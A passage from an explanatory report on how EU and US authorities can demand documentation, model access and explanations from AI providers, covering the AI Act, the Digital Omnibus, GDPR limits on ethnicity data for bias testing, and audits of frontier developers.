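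Better explanations would not have fixed this problem, because an enforcement agency first needs to know which employers use such tools. It could find out from a register, for instance, or from inspections that do not depend on complaints.

### What European authorities can demand

The AI Act gives officials stronger rights than Local Law 144 gives auditors. These rights depend on the type of system:

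| Who examines | What they examine | Access they can demand | Are explanations named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Most high-risk systems | Documentation and datasets; source code if other checks prove insufficient | No |
| AI Office, for AI systems | Systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model; systems in very large online platforms and search engines | The same, plus access to the system | Yes |
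| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Models that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | No |

The original Act gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, some powers over AI systems, and the Digital Omnibus expanded them significantly. The Office can now order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to preserve data and documents. Its officials can inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also appoint independent external auditors to assist it.

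This is the clearest legal power for an authority to demand explanations, but it does not prescribe their form. Technical documents, an engineer's answers or a set of attributions could all qualify. The access is more valuable than the explanations, because the Office could use it to recompute an attribution with its own baseline. Companies that refuse to cooperate face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

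The Office can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which should deter companies from inventing attributions. It is less clear whether a correct calculation could count as misleading because the company chose a baseline that made its model look good. The lender described earlier would be a good test case, because it compared each applicant with approved applicants from the same postcode and so always reported zero for postcode.

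Under the Digital Omnibus, national financial supervisors, rather than the AI Office, will usually oversee a bank's own credit model. They can require documentation and datasets, and can see the source code if testing and auditing are not enough, so they do not have to rely on the explanation the bank sends to an applicant.

Some countries are not ready to use these powers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having confirmed contact points for their national authorities. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had notified theirs subject to a final decision. The original deadline for appointing the authorities was August 2025.

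For general-purpose models, the Commission can first request documents. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models since 2 August 2026. A developer that denies access to its model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

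Access through an ordinary interface would let the Commission's experts run deletion tests, but computing gradients or examining internal features requires access to the model's weights. The phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover that access, but the Act mentions only source code, which describes a model's architecture but not what the model has learned.

### Data about ethnicity

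An examiner who wants to compare outcomes between ethnic groups needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus added an article that allows providers and deployers of AI systems to use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

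One condition bars the company from transmitting or transferring the data to other parties or letting them access it, which could obstruct an outside audit. Read literally, this permission would let a bank test its own model for ethnic bias but not show the individual records to an external auditor. The auditor might have to rely on totals from the bank or infer ethnicity from names and addresses, and that inference would need its own legal basis. The article also does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

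Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also ask the market surveillance authority for documentation that companies keep under the Act, and the authority must request it from the company where necessary. The documentation may list the model's inputs, which would help an equality body that suspects one of them is a proxy for ethnicity. Access to the documentation does not give the body a right to query the model.

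### Audits of frontier developers

Under one of the newest American measures, Illinois will require large frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's auditor registry, which dates from 2026, can help clients and regulators find auditors and check who they are, but being listed does not give an auditor access to a developer's model.

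Developers have also made promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

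An auditor who checks a frontier developer's safety measures mainly needs test results, internal records and the ability to run the model. Attributions could not replace any of these, but they might help her choose further tests. An embedded evaluator is well placed to compute attributions because she could run her own code on the real model.

An embedded evaluator would still depend on terms that the company can set. A developer could keep its promise to have one while restricting her as tightly as OpenAI restricted the outside researchers after the Hugging Face incident. The AI Office, by contrast, can order access and penalise a refusal, but only for systems within its remit.
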